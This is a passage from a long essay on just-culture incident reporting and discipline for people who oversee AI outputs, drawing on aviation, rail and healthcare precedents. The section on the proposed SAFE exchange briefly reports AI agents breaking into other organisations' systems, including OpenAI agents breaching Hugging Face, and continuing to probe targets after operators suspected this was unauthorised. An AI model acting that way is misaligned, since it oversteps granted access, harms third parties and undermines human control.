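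The employer also has to decide whether any reports should be compulsory. There is a good case for requiring overseers to report a wrong approval that could still harm someone, because the person affected may have no other way of finding out. A wider duty would discourage reporting, because an overseer who hadn't reported a trivial error would have broken a rule and would then have a reason to stay quiet about it. Reports of doubts, near misses and complaints about workload are better left voluntary.

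### Confidential or anonymous reports

Wei and Heim treat the anonymity of reporters as one of seven dimensions in the design of an incident reporting system. An anonymous report about an AI output can usually be traced to the overseer who approved it, because the analyst needs the case reference to find the fault, and anyone with access to the log can use that reference to look up who approved the case. An overseer who leaves the reference out protects herself but makes the fault hard to find. She also has no proof that she reported anything, which matters if her employer later finds the error and wants to discipline her.

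NASA partly solves this problem by keeping a report confidential at first and making it anonymous later. An employer could do the same, with the analyst knowing the overseer's name while there were questions to ask, then sending her a dated receipt and deleting her name from the report. The case reference would stay in a file that only the safety team could open.

A report can reveal who was involved even after their name is removed. The European regulation distinguishes "disidentified" information, from which personal data has been removed, from anonymised information, which also omits any detail that would let a reader infer who was involved. Aviation organisations may circulate disidentified information internally. But many AI overseers work in small teams, where a bulletin about an approval on Tuesday's late shift would identify the reviewer to everyone who was there. Internal bulletins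 about overseers' mistakes should therefore be anonymised, even if they lose some detail.

A fully anonymous route is still worth having for reports about working conditions. A content moderator who reports a quota of 2,000 items a shift does not need to cite a case or admit a mistake. The safety team can confirm the quota without knowing who complained.

### Protecting the report or the event

Suppose the benefits caseworker reports her mistake on Monday, and on Tuesday the family complains about the letter, which went out after all, giving the employer a second source. Under the European wording, the employer may not penalise her based on her report, but her case would be weaker if the employer could show that it acted on the complaint. Under the FAA's rules, a pilot in her position would still avoid the penalty, because the waiver applies however the agency learned of the violation.

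The American approach suits overseers better, since a wrong AI output usually leaves evidence outside the report. Protection that covers only the report will fail whenever somebody appeals, an auditor samples the file or a manager reads the log. An employer could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest error that they report in time, however the error comes to light.

Some people will report only when they expect to be caught. The FAA accepts this, since it lets a pilot file a report after an inspector has already called. An employer that accepts such reports gets the overseer's account of what she saw, what she assumed and how much time she had, which no complaint or log entry contains.

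A second objection is that careless reviewers could excuse anything by filling in a form. The FAA's conditions guard against this, but two of them need changing for AI oversight. The five-year rule makes sense for pilots, who seldom commit violations, but a reviewer who makes two mistakes in every 2,000 approvals would lose her protection on the first day. When one person files repeated reports, the safety team should instead review that person's workload, training and assigned cases.

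The exclusion for lack of competence needs more care. An employer must be able to move someone off a job they cannot do, and a member of the public whose benefits depend on the reviewer would expect that. But if the employer judges competence by counting reports, the overseer who reports errors most honestly will look the least competent. The employer should instead assess competence through audits that sample everybody's work, and leave the reports out of the assessment.

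### Deadlines and feedback

The FAA's ten-day filing limit once caused trouble for pilots who did not know they had done anything wrong. According to AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, some first heard of a problem when an inspector called them several weeks after the flight, too late to file. Many officials applied the waiver anyway, and a 2011 revision of the circular made this practice official by counting the ten days from when the pilot knew or should have known of the problem.

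For AI overseers, when the reporting deadline starts to run matters more than how many days it allows, because a wrongly rejected loan may come to light a year later, if at all. The deadline should run from when the overseer actually learns of the mistake, including when somebody else tells her. Running it from when she "should have known" is risky, because an employer could argue that the correct information was one click away and that she should have known at once. Ten days is a reasonable limit for the protection, provided she corrects or flags any decision that could still cause harm as soon as she finds it.

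How a team gives feedback depends partly on whether reports are confidential or anonymous. Once NASA has returned the strip, it has no name to write to, so it relies on bulletins. An internal team that still has the overseer's name can tell them what it found and what will change before deleting the name. The European regulation requires organisations to inform employees and contract staff regularly about the analysis and follow-up of events that led to action. Where the analysis identifies a risk, organisations must also send the authorities preliminary results within 30 days and final ones, in principle, within three months. An AI safety team could commit to the same deadlines for replying to overseers. If it decides to do nothing, it should tell the reporter why, since otherwise the reporter would probably think the report had been ignored.

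### Discipline from the logs

The caseworker's employer can find out what she did without her report. Its log may show that she approved the case at 10:12 after 45 seconds, never opened the tab with the source of the income, and cancelled the decision at 11:15. A manager who sorts the log by speed could find her and discipline her without seeing the report. He would have kept the promise of confidentiality, but her colleagues would still learn that it gave them little protection.

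A manager who hears that somebody has reported a mix-up between two people with the same name can also search the log for cancelled decisions until he finds the caseworker who reported it. In aviation, the FAA and the European Union address part of this problem by restricting the use of information derived from a report. But the manager could claim that he found the entry during a routine check, and the caseworker would have trouble proving otherwise. The software should therefore record who searches the log and whose decisions they look up. If the employer disciplines someone over an event she reported, it should have to show how it found the event.

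Airlines have a similar problem, because aircraft record how their crews fly. The FAA's enforcement order (2007) lists Flight Operational Quality Assurance, under which airlines analyse data from routine flights, among the agency's voluntary safety programmes, alongside the reporting programme that NASA runs. This is a precedent for treating routine recordings as safety data. Employers of overseers would still have to set their own limits on discipline, and the following limits would be a reasonable start.

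| Use of the log | Who may do it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a reported error | Safety team | Only the entries for that case and similar ones |
| Finding other cases with the same fault | Safety team and technical staff | Overseers' names replaced by codes |
| Measuring speed and override rates | Managers | Totals for a team large enough to hide individuals |
| Appraising or ranking an overseer | Nobody | Competence judged from audits that sample everyone |
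| Investigating suspected recklessness | A panel that includes someone who knows the job | A written reason, and access to the same entries for the overseer |
| Answering a court or regulator | Legal staff | Whatever the law requires |

Employers should be able to examine an individual's log in some cases. If a reviewer approves 2,000 outputs in ten minutes, nobody is overseeing the system, and the employer has to be able to find out why. The log can also clear an overseer by showing how little time she had and what was missing from her screen, so she should be able to see the entries and bring them to any hearing.

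Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26(6) will require deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These rules are meant to make systems traceable. They do not generally require deployers to time their staff, and they do not authorise deployers to use the logs for discipline. However, the logs of certain biometric identification systems must identify the people who verified a match.

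The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives overseers some protection, because it restricts reusing personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one and requires organisations to keep no more than they need. An overseer could argue that her employer collected the log to trace faults in the AI and may not use it to judge her performance. Her argument would be weaker if the employer had told staff from the start that it would use the log for both purposes. An internal rule against using the log for appraisal therefore gives her more certainty than the law does.

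How long to keep the records is harder to settle. Six months may be too short to trace a wrong decision that surfaces after a year, but keeping named approvals for longer gives a future manager more to search. One solution is to keep the inputs, outputs and software versions for longer, but replace each overseer's name with a code and give the safety team the key that links codes to names. The employer could then promise to restrict its own use of the data, though it could not promise that a court would never ask for it.

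### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The technology industry has begun to copy ASRS for AI security. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, to which organisations would send confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, wrote the draft. SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures, including failures in human operations, and recommend ways to prevent them. In early September, the Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed the plan as a request for comments.

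Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the proposal's main terms. Members would report cases where an AI system broke into another organisation's systems, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected this was unauthorised, as well as certain near misses. They would notify the affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

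SAFE resembles NASA's ASRS less closely than its supporters suggest. NASA sends information about accidents to other agencies with the names attached, and the FAA's waiver doesn't cover accidents, although the Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a system for analysing and responding to them. A break-in at another company is closer to an accident than to Accascina's airspace incident. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the software around an AI agent would serve as its flight recorder, but ASRS relies on people's own accounts, which are valuable largely because they include what a recorder would miss.

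Accascina supports the plan but thinks it lacks an equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest and no power to punish. Governance under the draft is meant to be neutral, with no single vendor in control, but governments and standards bodies can join only as "non-controlling observers". He fears the founding companies will decide what counts as an incident before anyone else has a say. He also wants the lessons to be public by default, and says a company whose system failed should not decide alone whether publishing them is safe.

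The alliance's membership is another weakness. Cybersecurity Dive points out that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to it, although incidents involving their models prompted much of the concern. Both companies are working with Google on a separate standards body, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays reporting by The Information. That body would write guidelines for reporting incidents and, under the current plan, operate without government oversight. Neither scheme would provide the public intermediary that Accascina has in mind.

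Existing law does not always require AI incidents to be reported or independently investigated. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses the case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited in scope.

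### Immunity for companies and protection for staff

SAFE offers its members no legal protection for what they disclose. Axios reports that the alliance is relying on cybersecurity's habit of sharing threat information, and an Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback". TinyFish is more sceptical. It quotes the draft as preserving the legal rights of regulators and affected parties, and warns that a claimant's lawyer could demand the evidence a member keeps for SAFE.

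In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores argued that pilots report to ASRS because they get limited immunity, and that lawmakers and their voters would be reluctant to offer AI companies the same protection after a summer of containment failures. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go off course even if nobody reports it, whereas the public learned of the AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

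The US government has since moved somewhat towards the companies' position. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a defence official in charge of designing a process. In November, officials on the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that companies would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article that relays Bloomberg's interview with an unnamed official. If this account is accurate, Flores was too pessimistic about regulators. His point about lawmakers still holds, because a recommendation to agencies is not a statute and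 would not obviously stop a private lawsuit.

The dispute concerns only companies, and neither outcome would protect an overseer from dismissal. A company with full immunity could still dismiss the person who approved an agent's action, and one without it might be more inclined to, since blaming her could help its defence. TinyFish lists human interventions among the evidence that SAFE members would preserve, so the record might show exactly what she approved and when.

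Aviation treats companies and individuals separately. The FAA's 2007 order lists a Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program for companies that disclose their own violations, apart from the programme that gives individuals the waiver. The case for immunity also differs. A company chooses its AI system, sets the workload and profits from both, so immunity might weaken its reason to make them safe. An overseer controls very little of this, and fear of punishment mainly keeps her from describing what went wrong.

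An employer can therefore protect its overseers before a law protects the employer itself. It already decides whom to discipline, and it can bind itself through a contract or staff agreement. SAFE could require its members to make such a promise and to remove staff names from evidence before submitting it. Since many overseers work for contractors, the promise would need to bind both the contractor and its client, as the European regulation does in aviation. Otherwise a client could keep its own promise and still ask the contractor to replace the overseer.

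## Telling honest error from recklessness

A promise not to punish honest errors means little unless the employer can tell them from reckless ones. Airlines, railways and hospitals often do this with a fixed series of questions. The questions work well enough in extreme cases, but people often disagree about less clear-cut conduct, and they judge it more harshly when they know that someone was seriously harmed.

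### Reason's decision tree

James Reason set out the best-known series of questions in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997). He started from the principle in criminal law that a crime normally requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act, so his questions begin with what the person intended. The investigator applies them to one unsafe act at a time, because several people may have contributed to the same accident.

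1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it is sabotage or something similar, and probably too serious for the organisation to deal with internally.
2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or unauthorised drugs? If so, the investigator asks whether they were treating a medical condition, which makes them less culpable. Reason's example is a co-pilot who misheard an altitude on the descent to Nairobi in 1975 while dosing himself for a tapeworm.
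3. Was the person knowingly breaking a safe operating procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? Someone who breaks a good procedure may have been reckless. Someone who breaks a bad one has committed what Reason calls a system-induced violation.
4. Could a peer have made the same error in the same circumstances? This is the substitution test. If the answer is no, the investigator looks for gaps in the person's training, selection or experience. An error that stems from such gaps is system-induced, and one that does not may be negligent.
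5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? A history does not make this error more blameworthy, but the person may need training or a different job.

Reason regards sabotage and recreational drug use as wholly unacceptable. He treats errors as blameless if a peer could have made them or if they stem from poor training. Cases in between need careful judgement. These include every knowing breach of a procedure, even a bad one, although Reason says that when the procedure is bad, the problem lies more with the system than with the person. He estimates from experience, without giving data, that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

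A person can fail the substitution test and still be blameless. The technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster had largely taught himself, and a properly trained colleague would not have worked as he did. The inquiry found him hardworking and traced the underlying problems to the system, which had given him too little training and supervision. An AI overseer whose only training was an hour of slides could be in the same position.

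Other industries have their own versions. Network Rail's *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* has four tests, which cover deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history. The answers lead to recommended actions for both the person and their manager. The just culture guide of England's National Health Service is similar, but includes a test of the person's health.

### What a peer would have done

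The result of the substitution test depends on how the question is worded. Neil Johnston, who devised the test, asked whether another person with comparable qualifications and experience would probably have behaved any differently. James Reason suggests also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same error. He quotes a British Airways order to its crews, which said the airline would consider discipline only if someone took a risk that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have taken.

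Suppose that 100 radiologists read the same scan, with the same AI result beside it, and 20 of them miss a tumour. Under Johnston's wording, a radiologist who misses it fails the test, because a substitute would probably have found it. Under Reason's wording she passes, because none of her peers could be sure that they would have found it. She would also be safe under the British Airways rule. The lenient wordings are better for decisions about discipline, because if a fifth of competent people miss something, an employer that punishes whoever was on duty is punishing bad luck. Johnston's wording is more useful for deciding who needs further training.

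Employers of AI overseers can often run this test instead of imagining the result. The software can insert the same case, with the same AI output and time limit, into the ordinary work of ten colleagues. Staff should know that such cases exist, but not which ones they are, because people look harder when they expect an error. In the simulation studies that Ratwani described, three-quarters of the physicians missed the error, so any physician who missed it would pass the test under all three wordings.

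The test works badly when a whole group has the same bad habit. If every nurse on a ward mutes the same alarm, every nurse passes. This is a good reason not to single one out, but the alarm still has to be turned back on. *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, a set of slides by Cromie from Trinity College Dublin, reproduces a later version of Reason's tree for aircraft maintenance. This version has a separate box for procedures that staff commonly ignore, so the investigator has to ask how the habit began.

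### Marx's three responses

Once an investigator has classified the conduct, the employer decides how to respond. David Marx advises employers to console people after an honest error, coach them after at-risk behaviour and discipline them for recklessness.

Marx, an aircraft engineer who later took a law degree, built a computerised tool that several US airlines used to decide whether discipline was warranted, and then wrote his primer for hospitals. Reason quotes him complaining that airlines and the regulator had created so many amnesty schemes that an employee "needs to be a lawyer to assess whether it is safe to come forward". An AI overseer ought to be able to tell from a single page whether she can safely report an error.

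Marx and Reason sort conduct slightly differently. Marx's categories depend on what the person believed about the risk, while Reason first asks whether a person who broke a procedure could have followed it. For example, an overseer might skip a workable check because she sincerely believes the machine never gets this kind of case wrong. Marx would coach her, but Reason's decision tree would class her conduct as possibly reckless.

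### The legal threshold in aviation

Under Article 16(10) of the European Union's aviation regulation, people who report, or whom a report mentions, lose their protection from their employer and the state in two cases. The first is wilful misconduct, which the regulation does not define. The second is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a "profound failure of professional responsibility" to take the care that the circumstances evidently required. In the second case, the conduct must also cause foreseeable damage to a person or property or seriously compromise aviation safety.

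Ordinary carelessness falls well short of this standard. The risk has to be obvious, so an overseer would not lose protection over a fault that her screen did not show. The care required depends on the circumstances, which would include her quota. Someone whose conduct seriously endangers others can lose protection even if luck prevents an accident. Losing protection does not mean that punishment must follow, and a member state may even choose to keep its protection against legal proceedings in these cases.

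An employer could adopt this threshold in its own rules for overseers. It would have to replace the reference to aviation safety with one to the safety and rights of people affected by the AI system's outputs. It should also define wilful misconduct, because a hostile manager could apply the phrase to any deliberate shortcut. A reasonable definition would cover only people who knew they could have followed the procedure and knew that ignoring it put someone at serious risk.

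### Four cases

The following cases are invented.

- A radiologist looks at a scan that an AI tool has marked as normal. She sees nothing wrong and agrees, but the scan shows a faint tumour.
- A benefits caseworker has to clear 1,350 cases in a shift of seven and a half hours, which allows 20 seconds for each. The office's rules tell him to read every record, which takes about two minutes. He approves a wrong decision after 20 seconds.
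- A content moderator mutes an alert for threats of violence because 19 out of 20 are false, and misses a real threat.
- An insurance reviewer signs off batches of AI decisions without opening any of the claims, although she had time to read them all. One of the rejected claims was valid.

Nobody here intended any harm or was under the influence of drugs, so for all four the investigation really begins at Reason's third question.

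| Case | Reason's tree | Marx's response | Article 16(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Blameless, if peers could have missed it too | Console | Keeps protection |
| Caseworker | System-induced violation | Unclear; coaching would not help | Keeps protection |
| Moderator | Depends on whether a workable rule against muting existed | Coach, unless she knew how many real threats she would miss | Probably keeps protection |
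| Insurance reviewer | Possible reckless violation | Coach or discipline, depending on what she believed | May lose protection |

The radiologist's case is easy if she followed the hospital's procedure. But if the hospital requires radiologists to record their own reading before they see the AI's result, and she looked at the AI's result first to save time, she knowingly broke a workable rule. On Reason's tree, her conduct then falls closer to recklessness, even though the tumour was just as hard to see.

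The caseworker cannot both follow the procedure and meet the target. Mascini similarly points out that authorities who react to disasters by tightening enforcement assume that the rules were good and that people could follow them. Marx's categories fit this case badly. The caseworker knows that 20 seconds is too short, so he is not taking a shortcut without seeing its risk, and a manager who read the definitions literally might call his behavior conscious disregard. But he did not choose the risk, and coaching could not teach him to read six times faster, so the person to coach is whoever set the target.

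How to judge the moderator depends on whether she knew how many real threats she would miss by muting the alert, which she may never have worked out. If the alert sounds 40 times a shift and one in 20 is real, muting it hides two real threats every shift. A moderator who thinks of the alert only as "usually wrong" has probably misjudged the risk, and needs coaching and a better alert. If her supervisor had shown her the figures and she muted it anyway, she would be much closer to recklessness. It also matters that her employer gave her a mute button and an alert that was wrong 38 times a shift.

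The insurance reviewer is the hardest to classify. She fares worst of the four under Reason's tree, because she knew the procedure and had time to follow it. But if the AI had been right about every claim she opened in her first six months, she may honestly have believed that opening more was pointless. Marx's approach would call for coaching if she believed that. Article 16(10) is no easier to apply, because reading claims was her whole job, but the risk may not have been obvious to someone who had never seen the system make a mistake.

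Another reason to consider discipline in her case is that she told her employer, with each signature, that a person had checked the claims when nobody had. The caseworker's approvals were misleading too, but his employer could have worked out from its own target that he was not reading the records. The reviewer's employer had given her enough time and had no such clue. If she had told her manager that she thought the checks were pointless, coaching would have been enough.

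### Automation bias after training

An employer may argue that just culture judges people by their training, so trusting a wrong output is no longer an honest error for an overseer who has taken a course on automation bias.

This argument fails for most lapses. Reason cites Willem Albert Wagenaar's observation that teaching people to appraise risks does little good once a wrong action has become a habit, because they then run the risk without thinking about it. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a common fallacy to believe that people can overcome a bias simply by being aware of it. A radiologist who has taken the course, examines the scan and still misses something has made an honest error.

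But automation bias does not excuse every kind of trust in a machine. It explains looking and failing to see better than it explains not looking at all, since a person can decide to open a file. If the course taught her a definite routine, such as recording her own reading first, and she skipped it with time to spare, the investigator should treat this as a breach of procedure. The breach may still call only for coaching, because routine shortcuts can become automatic. It would be reckless if, for example, she knew the tool was failing on this type of scan and still did not look.

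The employer should also have to show that the course works. If trained overseers miss as many planted errors as untrained ones, the training has not changed what a competent person would do, and the employer has no good reason to hold trained overseers to a higher standard.

### How far judges agree

All these tests depend on people applying them consistently. In an experiment, Lea and colleagues gave 212 people three fictional hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation. The researchers kept the events and findings the same but varied the harm to the patient, so each participant read about one incident with little or no harm, one with severe harm and one death.

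Participants rated how responsible the staff were on a scale from one to five. The average rose from 2.99 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Participants could also choose from a list of recommendations, some of them punitive. The share of healthcare staff who chose a punitive recommendation rose from 12.7% to 25.4%. Among experts in patient safety it rose from 14.6% to 24.4%, a difference of only four people. The researchers recruited participants through social media and gave them a questionnaire, which differs from running a disciplinary hearing, so the size of the effect in real cases is uncertain.

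Who was judging affected the ratings more than the outcome did. Members of the public rated staff responsibility at 3.67 on average, while clinicians with expertise in patient safety rated it at 2.82. People who had been victims of an incident, or whose close relatives had, gave ratings about half a point higher than others did, roughly twice the difference that a death made.

People also disagree about how to classify unsafe behaviour when nobody dies. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed short videos of unsafe care to 449 people in Spain, including clinicians, managers, journalists and patient representatives. They deliberately left out fatal outcomes. Participants received definitions and classified each behaviour as honest error, at-risk behaviour or recklessness. Only 48.4% of their answers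 matched the classification the researchers had agreed in advance; random guessing would have matched about a third.

Agreement was highest for recklessness, at 67.4%, which is somewhat reassuring because recklessness is the category that leads to discipline. But when the researchers considered conduct reckless, about a third of the judgements put it in a milder category. The researchers classified the conduct by consensus, not against an independent standard. They also excluded anyone who had served on a patient safety or just culture committee, so an experienced panel might agree more often.

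Cromie found a similar pattern in an aviation maintenance company. In one scenario, a junior technician called George uses an unapproved tool and damages a part, which costs the company $200,000. Respondents choose a penalty, from none to dismissal, and then learn more. The company had only one of the correct tools, and George would have had to wait an hour for it. He had often seen senior colleagues use the unapproved one, and his manager had just told him the job had better be finished soon. That morning, he had learned from a doctor's letter that he needed tests on a lump on his head.

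Cromie concluded that the company's staff reasoned in line with just culture but started from different levels of punishment. His slides show managers, long-serving staff and European sites as more lenient, and operational staff, newer employees and North American sites as harsher. The slides give no sample sizes, so it is unclear how large or reliable these differences are. *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers* (Schuit and Scott, 2021), which used interviews and surveys at several airlines, also found that pilots and managers saw culpability decisions differently.

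### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker objects to the idea of a clear line between honest error and recklessness. His article *Just Culture* argues that people create blame by how they describe an incident, rather than discovering it as a fixed property of the act. The same event might be a failure of training, organisation or politics, and each description suggests a different remedy. Dekker therefore thinks the important question is who gets to draw the line.

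The 2013 train crash near Santiago de Compostela, which Cromie uses in his slides, shows how leaving out context can make someone look reckless. On one account, the driver was on his phone at twice the speed limit and had boasted about how fast he drove. On a fuller account, the caller was the railway's own inspector, the speeds he had boasted of were normal on high-speed track, and the curve had no technology that would have slowed the train for him. People who oversee AI can also be judged on a partial account. "Approved in 20 seconds without opening the record" and "met the target that his manager set" are both accurate descriptions of the caseworker, but only the first can come straight from a log. Somebody has to ask about the target to learn the second.

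Some practitioners share Dekker's doubts about procedure. In EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), Tony Licu, who heads its safety unit, suggests that flow diagrams and substitution tests can overcomplicate what is really a matter of treating people fairly.

The evidence supports Dekker's view that it matters who judges, since the differences between groups of judges in Lea's experiment were larger than the effect of the outcome. It gives less support to the idea that blame depends entirely on how the act is described. Participants in the Spanish study came from very different backgrounds, yet they recognised recklessness where the researchers did in two-thirds of their judgements. An employer that abandoned its list of questions would also leave more to the opinion of whoever chaired the hearing. The British Airways rule already has this problem, because it applies when "in the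 Company's opinion" no prudent employee would have taken the risk. Overseers need both published questions and some control over who asks them.

### The restorative alternative

Dekker does not want to exonerate everyone. He distinguishes backward-looking accountability, which punishes, from forward-looking accountability. Restorative just culture is an attempt to practice the forward-looking kind by repairing the damage and restoring the wellbeing of everyone involved.

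van Baarle, Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations*, followed attempts to do this at three mental health organisations and two hospitals in the Netherlands. At one organisation, professionals had violated patients' sexual boundaries, and staff later discussed what had happened with two of the former patients. Two years after the events, some of the employees still burst into tears. Staff in the study valued open discussion and the chance to talk about their emotions. However, some felt that avoiding blame made it hard to ask colleagues to take responsibility, and one asked how open anybody could be when the report might go to the inspectorate.

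The study does not show that the approach made care safer or led staff to report more. The five organisations had volunteered, there was no comparison group, and the researchers relied on interviews and observation.

An employer could try a modest version of After Action Review with its AI overseers. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* describes this debriefing method, used in Irish healthcare, in which staff meet as equals to discuss what they expected to happen, what happened, why the two differed and what they learned. The caseworker with the 20-second target could attend with his manager and someone from the team that bought the AI system. The method is unsuitable for violence or abuse, and if participants discover wilful wrongdoing, the facilitator must be able to refer it to someone with authority to investigate.

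The main objection is that people who are harmed are owed accountability, and a meeting among staff can leave them out. A family that went a month without benefits may feel that the employer and its employee have forgiven each other at the family's expense. Reason adds that a blanket amnesty would offend natural justice. He says front-line staff usually know who habitually bends the rules, and lose faith in the disciplinary system when they see those people go unpunished.

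These are good reasons to keep disciplining recklessness, but they do not justify punishing honest errors. The family needs its money back, an explanation and evidence that the fault will not recur, and only the employer can provide all three. Punishing the caseworker would also come too late to do much good, because a wrong AI decision may take a year to surface. According to Reason, delayed punishment generally fails to improve behaviour and causes resentment.

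It is harder to say whether the family should also help judge the overseer. Past victims in Lea's experiment judged staff more severely, but they were not necessarily wrong, because professionals may be too forgiving of one another. A sensible compromise would let the family describe what happened to them, question the employer and learn what it has changed, while a separate panel classifies the overseer's conduct.

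### Safeguards for the hearing

The panel should begin with the employer. In Reason's order, the investigator asks whether a procedure was workable only after establishing that the person broke it, and by then the person already looks guilty. For an AI overseer, the panel should first find out how much time the target allowed, what the screen showed, what the training covered, whether the overseer had the authority to refuse an output, and whether anyone had reported the same fault before. If the target made the check impossible, the panel can usually stop examining the overseer's conduct and turn to the manager who set the target. Network Rail's guide provides a precedent by including recommended actions for managers.

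Next, the panel should judge the overseer's conduct before it knows how much harm followed. Someone outside the panel can prepare the file and leave out the outcome. The panel then records its classification and reasons, and may change them later only if it explains in writing which new fact about the conduct justifies the change. This is easier in AI oversight than in aviation, because the harm from a wrong decision may not emerge for months. Some airlines have also tried to restrain managers after an expensive mistake. The organisation behind one maintenance policy says, in an account published by the Flight Safety Foundation, that the policy's greatest benefit is preventing rash decisions to discipline "the last person who touched the airplane".

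Hiding the outcome removes only part of the bias. Participants in Lea's experiment rated the incidents highly avoidable, about four out of five, even when there was little or no harm, and a panel that knows it is reviewing a mistake may do the same. The employer could therefore mix the overseer's approval with nine similar ones by her colleagues, most of them correct, and ask the panel which of the ten people took too little care. If the panel cannot pick her out, her conduct was probably normal for the job. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI overseers, so it would be worth trying on old cases first.

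At least one member of the panel should be a peer who has recently worked on the same system with the same target. The peer's role is to supply knowledge, not necessarily leniency, since Cromie's slides put operational staff at the harsher end. Two or three peers would be better, and the overseers should choose them. A contractor's staff should be able to choose one of their own, because a permanent employee of the client may have had more time for each case.

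Finally, the overseer needs a way to appeal. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority accepts challenges to its own decisions, and its *Safety reporting and Just Culture* directs people to an Independent Review Panel and a separate formal process. An employer should send appeals to someone who had no part in the first decision and does not manage the overseer or anyone on the original panel. That person should see the log entries the panel saw and be able to overturn the classification as well as the penalty, because a record of recklessness could follow an overseer to her next job even if she keeps this one.

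## Where protection ends: courts, prosecutors and professional regulators

An employer can promise not to discipline an overseer who reports an honest error, even one that badly hurt someone, but that promise binds only the employer. A prosecutor acts for the state, an injured person has their own right to sue, and a licensing body has to decide whether someone is fit to practise. Any of them may ask for the report.

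Criminal law can also punish conduct that an employer's just culture policy would forgive. Under the European aviation rules, people lose their protection only for wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. But Article 237 of the Swiss criminal code, reproduced in EUROCONTROL's *HindSight 35* (2023), allows up to three years in prison for someone who endangers lives by disrupting public traffic through simple negligence.

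### What the European regulation asks of states

Regulation 376/2014 deliberately leaves much of this gap open. National criminal law takes precedence over its limits on proceedings against people who report, and the European Union says in the preamble that those limits do not affect third parties' right to bring civil claims. The regulation bans the use of reports against reporters in disciplinary and administrative proceedings. States may extend that ban to civil and criminal trials, but they don't have to.

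Licensing authorities also keep some freedom to act. Under Article 16(5), nothing prevents states from taking action necessary for aviation safety, so an authority could presumably retrain or ground a pilot whose report suggested that he was unfit to fly. The purpose would be safety rather than punishment, but the pilot might still experience it as punishment.

Article 15(4) requires each state to ensure that its aviation and judicial authorities cooperate through "advance administrative arrangements". These arrangements must balance the administration of justice against the continued supply of safety information, and the preamble says they should cover access to reports in the national database. Each state decides the details.

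In EUROCONTROL's magazine, Katja van Bijsterveldt and Aco Verhaegh, two officials of the Dutch Public Prosecution Service, describe how the Netherlands handles aviation safety reports. Prosecutors cannot read the reports. A bureau in the civil aviation authority reads them and alerts the national aviation prosecutor only if it suspects intent or gross negligence. The bureau and the prosecutors meet regularly, with people from the industry present, to discuss how to apply these criteria. Prosecutors must still open an investigation if they learn of an offence in some other way, but they can decide not to prosecute. In cases involving airlines or air traffic control, they prosecute only when intent or gross negligence has led to an accident, a serious incident, endangerment or persistent violations.

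A gatekeeper can also hold back too much. A 77-year-old private pilot took off from a taxiway with two passengers and barely cleared an aircraft with 11 people on board. The bureau saw no gross negligence in the report and did not pass it on, and the aviation authority saw no way to intervene. Prosecutors learned of the incident more than a year later, after a second report described a dangerous landing. The pilot then gave up his licence, and the prosecutors dismissed the case.

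The AI Act does not require any such arrangement for overseers' reports. The Dutch model would be hard to copy for AI in general, because it relies on one specialist prosecutor and on police officers who fly aircraft themselves. No prosecutor could know benefits, radiology and lending equally well. A health ministry or a financial regulator might be able to set up a similar arrangement for its own sector.

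### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, had to give Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, a sedative before a scan. Murphey had come in two days earlier with bleeding around the brain. Vaught typed "VE", for the brand name Versed, into an automated dispensing cabinet, when she should have searched for the generic name, midazolam. She then used an override that unlocked many more drugs, typed "VE" again and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles.

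Vaught read on the back of the vial that she had to mix the drug before use, but she did not check the name on the front. Murphey went into cardiac arrest in the imaging unit and died the next day, after the hospital withdrew life support. Vaught told other staff that she had given vecuronium and admitted several mistakes, which state investigators later set out in their report.

The hospital did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to, and it told the county medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. It dismissed Vaught in January 2018 and reached a settlement with the family that prevents them from disclosing details of the death.

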